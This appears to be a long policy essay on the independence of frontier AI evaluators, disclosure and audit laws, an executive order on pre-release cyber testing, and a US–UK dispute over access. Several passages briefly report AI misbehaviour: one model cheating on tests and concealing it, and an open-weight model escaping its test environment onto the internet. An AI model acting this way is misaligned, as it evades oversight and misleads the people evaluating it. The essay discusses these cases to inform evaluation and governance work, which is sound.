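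Evaluators who think a developer might retaliate can feel pressure even if the developer never threatens or intends to do so. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker to make the same point about researchers who depend on infrastructure that the industry controls.

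An evaluator can reduce the pressure by working with several developers, or by testing models after release. If it can learn three-fifths of what it needs from the public version, it loses only 2 points per model if excluded, or 16 in total, so publishing the minor criticism is worthwhile if it raises the risk of exclusion by no more than 12.5 percentage points. Reputation also helps, because a well-known evaluator would embarrass a developer by announcing that it had lost access after a critical report, while few people would notice if the same thing happened to a new group with three employees. An evaluator caught softening its findings would also lose its readers' trust.

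A developer can remove most of the pressure on evaluators by promising them access to its next several models, whatever they publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal for evaluators who work inside companies, recommends a written agreement that covers access rights, independence and legal protection, among other things. It also suggests rotating evaluators, because people who work together repeatedly may become too friendly. The developer should have to fix the rotation schedule beforehand, because otherwise it could use rotation as a pretext for removing a critic.

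### Do evaluators soften their findings in practice?

METR provides useful evidence on both sides, because it often notes in its reports how the developer was involved. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had detected more cheating than with any other public model tested on the same setup, and described the model as concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI approved the report anyway. In November, OpenAI said it was hosting four groups on its premises, including METR, so the report evidently hadn't ended the relationship.

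METR also published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. The month before, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* had listed an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 done in partnership with Anthropic. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it thought it needed more time. An evaluator concerned only with keeping its access would probably have given some kind of score.

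In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed a pilot project with several companies. It offered participants a "silent exit" option, apparently so that a company could drop out without publicity. It was also fairly reluctant to dispute redactions, and it refrained from some unflattering claims. It left various supporting details out of the final report without marking each omission. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response.

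This is roughly what the calculation predicts. METR was willing to publish serious criticism and made concessions mostly on smaller matters. Its openness about them is reassuring in one way, since a thoroughly captured evaluator wouldn't disclose its concessions. But METR is better known and better funded than most evaluators, so it has more freedom to annoy a developer. Evaluators with less recognition and funding may make larger concessions without disclosing them.

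It is much harder to find out whether developers drop their critics. A company that stops inviting an evaluator doesn't have to announce it or give a reason, and the evaluator may be unable to discuss it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codenames. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders wouldn't notice if a developer stopped inviting an evaluator.

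A visible exclusion can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's decision not to let UK AISI test the successor to Mythos 5 doesn't on its own show that the company was punishing UK AISI, because a developer might also leave out an evaluator over a rushed schedule, a security concern or a poor test. So the lack of a well-documented case of retaliation is only weak evidence that retaliation doesn't happen.

### Who pays the evaluators

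OpenAI's rule that pay never depends on results prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. They add that other industries have had repeated trouble when companies chose their own auditors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators that depend on developers' money with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities.

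Some other industries limit the share of an audit firm's annual fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This would be difficult to copy in AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator paid equally by six frontier developers would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need seven equal clients to get under 15% and eleven to get under 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work.

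SecureBio asks for-profit companies to fund some of its assessments and accepts no money from them for others. It states in each public report whether it was paid. This is a decent compromise because readers can compare the paid reports with the unpaid ones. But disclosure doesn't remove the financial incentive, and readers still have to guess how much a developer's payment affected a report.

METR refuses payment from AI companies. It says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, connected the policy to METR's role in independently assessing developers' arguments in a fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. The policy makes hiring harder, because METR competes for staff with companies that offer enormous salaries, and the amount it can raise limits its hiring.

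METR refuses payment but still isn't fully independent. Developers give it large amounts of free model use, in some cases for its general research as well as for specific evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". At the time, METR also accepted donations from employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and it capped these donations at half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

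Adan and colleagues studied how much difference such arrangements make in 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. They treated philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly so because the provider could withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the resources achieved at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the definitions, since their measure of independence includes being able to continue without a provider's consent. It still describes METR's position well, because METR can choose its own tests but can't run them on an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

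Philanthropy, from both foundations and individuals, pays for most of METR's work. METR also gets public money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Some donors may want evaluators to find that AI is dangerous, but METR has many donors, and none of them decides whether it gets access to the next model. The larger problem is that donations may not keep up with the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money.

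A common fund would help only if the developers didn't control who received the money. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it would be an odd choice for selecting the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, large customers, and insurers. Insurers have a reason to assess risks accurately because they lose money if they underestimate them. But they would have less reason to care about damage beyond their policy limits, which includes the worst disasters. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these options work, and recommended research before choosing one.

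### Evaluators with a stake in the developer

Some testers have much more at stake in the result than a fee. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 before release and concluded that it had one of the strongest safety profiles among OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's system card. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was about to sell GPT-5 through its own products.

Microsoft also had good reasons to look for faults, since its customers would blame it for any failures, and its staff probably had better access to OpenAI's engineers than a small non-profit would. Its private findings may therefore have been very useful to OpenAI. But its public praise is about as good evidence of the model's safety as praise from a reviewer whom the developer picked for past enthusiasm. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Competitors have an incentive to find faults,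 though each may be lenient if it expects to be tested in return.

Individuals have financial stakes too, because many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers and own shares. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell their shares quickly, so some could only advise on technical questions while someone else leads the audit.

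### The evaluators' own standard

Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025: Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model any prompts they like, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat their tests. They must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results. Their payment can't depend on those results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

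Evaluators need control over the scope of their work, not just the freedom to report honestly. The Frontier Model Forum says one use of outside assessments is to confirm a developer's own claims. An evaluator hired for that purpose can do honest work and still miss the most dangerous thing about a model because the developer made no claim about it.

SecureBio, a member, has published rules for applying the standard. It asks for model versions with and without safeguards, and reports which versions it got and whether its access was sufficient. It publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers don't have to rely on a developer's excerpts. Developers can review the report before publication to identify confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts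 anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published supplier terms, which require written approval and don't limit the reasons for refusing it. Yet SecureBio tested both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms than the excerpts contain, or it may be relying on OpenAI not to use its full rights. Outsiders can't tell which, because the contracts are confidential. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the rest of the terms.

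AEF-1 also leaves the developer free to decide whom to invite. Its main power is that respected evaluators might refuse to work on worse terms. That could be effective if nearly all of them refused, since a developer that wanted to name a credible evaluator in its system card would have to offer acceptable conditions. But a developer could also hire a less demanding evaluator, and many readers wouldn't know the difference.

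### Disclosure laws and the Illinois audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish information about their safety assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, imposes the same duty, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the other two laws. A developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it can apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The duty also gives evaluators no right to publish their own account of the testing.

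Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the threshold for the audit duty as revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small for companies of this size, so fear of embarrassment will probably do more than the fines to make them comply.

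Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions, although it may impose security and confidentiality rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That should prevent a major shareholder from auditing the company, but it presumably doesn't cover ordinary audit fees, since the law has the developer hire the auditor.

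The audit checks only whether a developer complied with the law's requirements for its framework, the document in which the developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. A developer that promises little can therefore keep its promises easily. The audit happens once a year, regardless of release dates, so it could find a problem months after the public started using the model. For pre-release testing, it might be most useful for checking whether a developer did the outside testing its framework describes.

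The public will see only part of the audit's results. According to Crowell & Moring, the developer has to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. But the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says the public will get redacted audit reports. A redacted report keeps the auditor's words, while a summary lets the developer choose the wording.

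New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, originally part of the RAISE Act, but it was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The technology industry also lobbied hard against the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still asking experts how independent an outside evaluator had to be under the Code of Practice, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows.

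### The White House accord's auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If they do, they will have auditors much sooner than Illinois requires.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should check. A company could use the gap to pick a firm that is likely to interpret the standards leniently.

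| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator or auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, voluntary since December 2025 | The developer, though evaluators can refuse poor terms | The developer or someone else, with disclosure | The developer, and the public if the evaluator can publish |
| California and New York disclosure laws | The developer, if it uses an evaluator at all | Left open | The public sees the developer's account |
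| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, presumably | The developer sees the full report; the public sees a summary or redacted version |
| White House accord, by 31 December 2026 | The company | The company, presumably | Unclear |

All four leave the choice with the developer. Financial audits in the United States also leave it with the company being audited, but Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors and punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, so that auditors have to worry about an inspector as well as their client. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would have board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

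Setting up such a body could take years, and the six companies need auditors this month. The companies could still make the appointments more credible by hiring each auditor for several years, giving up the right to dismiss it over its findings, and publishing the contract.

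## How do government testers get access, and which government goes first?

Government testers depend on developers' consent almost as much as METR does, though they don't take developers' money. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a company to hand over an unreleased model. The large American developers have mostly cooperated, and for years the main complaint in Britain was that companies shared their models late. Then, in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until US agencies had tested them.

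### What governments can test

Evaluators need classified information to check some of a model's answers. For example, if a model explains how to build a nuclear device, a private evaluator may be unable to tell whether the explanation is right, because the people who know aren't allowed to say. A government can assign the evaluation to someone with a security clearance, who can compare the model's answer with classified material at a secure site.

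CAISI has arrangements of this kind with several developers. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the three companies' models in classified environments and study versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Some private evaluators also get such versions, but a standing agreement can let government testers settle confidentiality in advance and have their software and cleared staff ready when a model arrives.

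Governments can also do more with a test result than private evaluators can. If a model is very good at breaking into software that hospitals use, a private evaluator can tell the developer and perhaps publish a warning. A government can also repair its own systems and help the hospitals before the model comes out. This is a good reason for governments to test early, and the White House used a version of it to argue that the United States should test first.

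### Britain's access since 2023

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying the pace of development surprised even them. That November, Sunak announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and didn't specify how long before launch a government should get a model.

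The companies were slow to follow through. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had not yet given the institute a model before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. He had a point, since *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, and a company two weeks from a launch can't easily host testers from all of them.

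The next argument was about what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, but only after the March release. The parliamentarians argued in their letter that the label made no difference, since the public could already use the model. They were right, at least for the purpose of outside testing. UK AISI could still have found faults in time for the final version, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model already had access to it.

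By 2026, Britain's access was much better. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But companies still gave this access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to require it, and that only legislation could change that.

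### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first standing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind. The agreements promised access to major new models before and after public release. They were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

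Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before each was released, so they didn't have to decide which institute should go first.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and kept the agreements but renegotiated them to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described them as providing for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations. It now had agreements with five large developers, but not with Meta.

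The Commerce Department soon deleted the details of the May agreements from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. The deletion didn't by itself cancel the agreements, but it left the public with even less information about arrangements that had never been very open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

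CAISI also lost two directors between April and July. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the administration had removed Collin Burns in April, four days after Burns took over. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director then ran CAISI temporarily. A company deciding how much to share with CAISI might reasonably have wondered who would be running it at the next launch.

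### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section deals with testing before release. Trump gave that job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and code-breaking service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days, until 1 August. The Commerce Department, through NIST, got only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI.

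The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, and several other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

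They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners.

The 30 days in the second item come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait much longer. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA three days would comply with the order. The full period contains about 21 weekdays, close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

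In return, the order calls for the government to safeguard confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, protect against insider risks, and limit how agencies use and disclose what they receive. Developers would want these protections before giving a spy agency access to their most valuable product.

The last clause of the section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. If the NSA finds that a model can shut down a power grid, the agency can tell the developer and ask for a delay, but the order doesn't authorise it to require one.

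The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, identified three ways the review process could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. It also noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on existing budgets, which left the resources for the work unclear.

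The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, how many days of access agencies would normally request, or what would happen if a test went badly.

### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

The order's test covers only one of the four dangers that signatories of the EU's Code must assess. It doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape its developer's control.

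A model that is only moderately good at hacking but excellent at virology would fall below the threshold, so the framework would not give the government early access to it. This may be rare among general-purpose models, because those that are best at hacking tend to be the best at most other things too. The threshold would probably cover most new flagship models from the leading developers, but it is more likely to miss a specialised biology model. Even when a general-purpose model meets the threshold, the classified test measures only cyber ability, so other people have to test its other abilities.

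CAISI could do some of this testing. Its agreements with developers cover national security risks in general, and the three companies that signed in May did so before the order existed. Private evaluators also test for biological risks and scheming. So the gap in the order wouldn't matter much if the administration supported CAISI and gave it time with each model, but in June the administration seemed to be doing the opposite.

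The government also can't learn from a test of ability what a model will do when nobody has asked it to hack anything. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August 2026, according to Khanna. The researcher who reported the escape thought the model was very good at pursuing a goal "by any means necessary". Some of the most worrying models may have only average hacking skill but use it with very little restraint. A benchmark might show that a model has the skill to escape, but testers have to watch how it behaves to find out whether it would, as Apollo Research does in its tests for deception.

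The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. It uses "safety" for things like aligning models with human values and "security" for protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks. The distinction is useful, but a model that hacks its way out of a test environment is both a safety problem and a security problem.

### CAISI's missing reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The Journal's sources said the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally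 and working with other agencies.

Some administration officials disapproved of the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Members of both parties in Congress complained. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and accepted that some details had to stay secret, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that American businesses had benefited from CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna's letter added that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it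 to study this and publish its evaluations as appropriate.

In July, however, CAISI and UK AISI did publish a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This suggests that CAISI could still publish a warning about a Chinese model. It gives much less reason to think CAISI could do the same for American models, which developers share in confidence before release.

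### Which parts of a test need to be secret

The case for keeping the test itself secret is strong. A developer that knew the questions could improve its model's score without making the model safer. That matters more here than it did with FrontierMath because the result affects who gets to use the model. The NSA's questions might also reveal which weaknesses it knows about in foreign or American systems, and a foreign spy service would learn a lot from a list of the attacks the NSA considers hard.

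Developers will probably share more with government testers, as with private evaluators, if they don't expect the information to appear in a public report. In the 30 days before a launch, CAISI would probably benefit more from being able to talk to a developer's engineers than from having permission to publish.

But very little of this applies to the framework. The White House could publish the dangers it tests for, the minimum time agencies need, who makes the decision, how a developer can challenge it, and how many models the agencies have tested, without revealing any test questions or company secrets. Without published rules, a developer can't tell whether the government treats it the same as its competitors, and outside researchers can't point out that the threshold is in the wrong place or tell whether an agency spent three days on a test that needed 30.

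Deciding what to publish about individual models is harder. A report that an American model can break into a common type of router could help criminals if it comes out before the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. Delaying publication would avoid most of this risk. CAISI could publish a short statement at launch saying that it had tested the model, for how long and for which dangers, and then publish its findings a few months later, once the flaws were fixed.

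The US government also becomes a target if it holds sensitive material about unreleased models. The Next Web mentions that several federal officials had questioned pre-release access because foreign spies might target it. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about collecting model details in federal systems. These are reasons for care, but the developers are not very secure either. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (quoted in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A government tester who works through the developer's own interface never holds a copy of the model, so spies would have less to steal from the government.

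UK AISI has its own problems with openness. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of the House of Commons business committee, complained in September 2026 that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet, then offered a date when members of the committee would be away. This is less serious than a ban on public reports, but when testing depends on confidential relationships with companies, legislators are among the few people who might be able to ask what the testers found.

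### The request to make Britain wait

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

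If so, the policy had not previously caused Britain much trouble. UK AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before release, and OpenAI gave it at least limited time with GPT-6 Astra. American agencies might have gone first each time and still left the British enough time. Something stricter seems to have happened in September.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House's request, while Butcher later wrote that the White House had ordered the restriction. Anthropic declined to comment. Either way, the White House's involvement makes it less likely that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI for something it had found or published.

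The request also came during a busy month for launches. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. British testers could presumably use these models once they were public, but that access came too late to warn the developer before launch and wouldn't have included versions without safeguards. They didn't have even public access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1.

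On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher relays the Telegraph's explanation that British AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied privately for the change.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that Britain got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The interruption must have been longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story ran. UK AISI usually gets fewer than 17 days with a model before launch, so a pause that long could easily take up the whole testing window.

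### What waiting costs the second tester

Suppose a developer has a version worth testing 28 days before its planned launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If American and British testers start together, each can have up to 28 days. If the British have to wait for a two-week American review, they have 14 days. If the Americans take the full 30 days, the developer has to postpone its launch by two days to let them finish, and the British get no time unless it postpones further.

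| American review | Days left for the British, if launch is 28 days away | Days left, if launch is 42 days away |
|---|---|---|
| Both test at the same time | 28 | 42 |
| 7 days | 21 | 35 |
| 14 days | 14 | 28 |
| 30 days | 0 | 12 |

These are calendar days, counted as if the British start as soon as the Americans finish. In practice the handover would also take some time. The second tester will probably see a version closer to the final one, but the developer will have less time to fix any fault that tester finds.

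The order's 30 days make this less severe for a covered model that goes to trusted partners first. UK AISI could test the model while those partners were using it and still finish before any public release, but only if the American government agreed to count an allied government's testers as trusted partners.

The American argument for going first is strongest for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. An agency that learns of such a flaw early can repair its own systems while few people know about it. But British hospitals use many of the same operating systems and browsers as American ones, so they need the same repairs. A rule that protects the first country's systems by withholding this information from the second benefits only the first, and it also gives up a second opinion from experienced testers.

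A head start of a few days seems reasonable for a model with extreme hacking abilities, if the American agencies have a specific flaw to deal with. There is much less reason to require one for every new frontier model, and almost none to let the first review continue until launch. The two institutes showed with o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026 that they can work on a model together.

### Who can delay a release

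| Who | Can it demand a model before release? | Can it delay or restrict a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No |
| CAISI | No, its agreements are voluntary | No |
| NSA and the other agencies named in the order | No, the framework is voluntary | Not under Executive Order 14409 |
| US Commerce Department | The order gives it no such power | Yes, it used export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
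| European Commission | It can require access in order to evaluate a model | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| The developer | It already has the model | Yes, for any reason |

UK AISI and CAISI know the models better than other testers do, but have the least power over them. If either finds something frightening the day before a launch, it can only try to persuade the developer to act. This often works, because a company would look terrible if it ignored a warning and the danger then materialised. But it depends on someone eventually finding out about the warning, which is less likely if the testers can't publish.

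The order's clause denying any licensing power also protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can derive from that section and leaves the government's other powers in place. The framework would not yet have existed ten days after Trump signed the order, but the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 that same month. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said the national security grounds were vaguely specified and noted that the administration might even pre-empt its own testing window.

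Requests from the White House are also hard to refuse. In February, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found this an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, but other companies had seen what could happen if they disagreed with the government. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story, adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

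Both accounts can be true, because the government may have no formal approval process and still get what it wants by asking. For safety, this informal power is better than none, since it could stop a dangerous launch within hours. But it has no published standard of evidence, no time limit and no obvious way to appeal, and officials can use it for reasons that have little to do with test results. The September request fits this pattern because it needed no new law, and the White House could repeat it before any launch.

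Congress could replace some voluntary testing with legal requirements. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Service also suggests that Congress consider how the administration's action against Anthropic might affect other companies' willingness to take part in voluntary testing. Companies may share more for fear of the consequences of refusing, or less for fear of what the government will do with the results.

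Britain is still asking AI companies for access. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks, and plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government has also committed another £500 million to a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

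More money will help UK AISI test models faster, but it won't get the institute a model that Washington wants to keep in the US. A British law wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, which might have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a developer could comply by not offering the model in Britain, and it would have little choice if US export controls barred it from sharing the model.

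## When only selected partners get a model, is that safety or marketing?

Some of the strongest models of 2026 went only to organisations on a list, or reached them weeks before anyone else. In April, Anthropic itself drew up the best-known list, for Claude Mythos Preview. By July, the White House was reportedly approving the names on such lists. The usual reason for restricting a release is to let defenders fix their software before attackers get the same tool. But restricting a model also makes it seem remarkable to everyone else.

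### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restricted release on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first. The launch partners were cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

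Anthropic gave three examples of what the model had found. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

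Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of words a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, since it valued them at its own price for a model that nobody else sold. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

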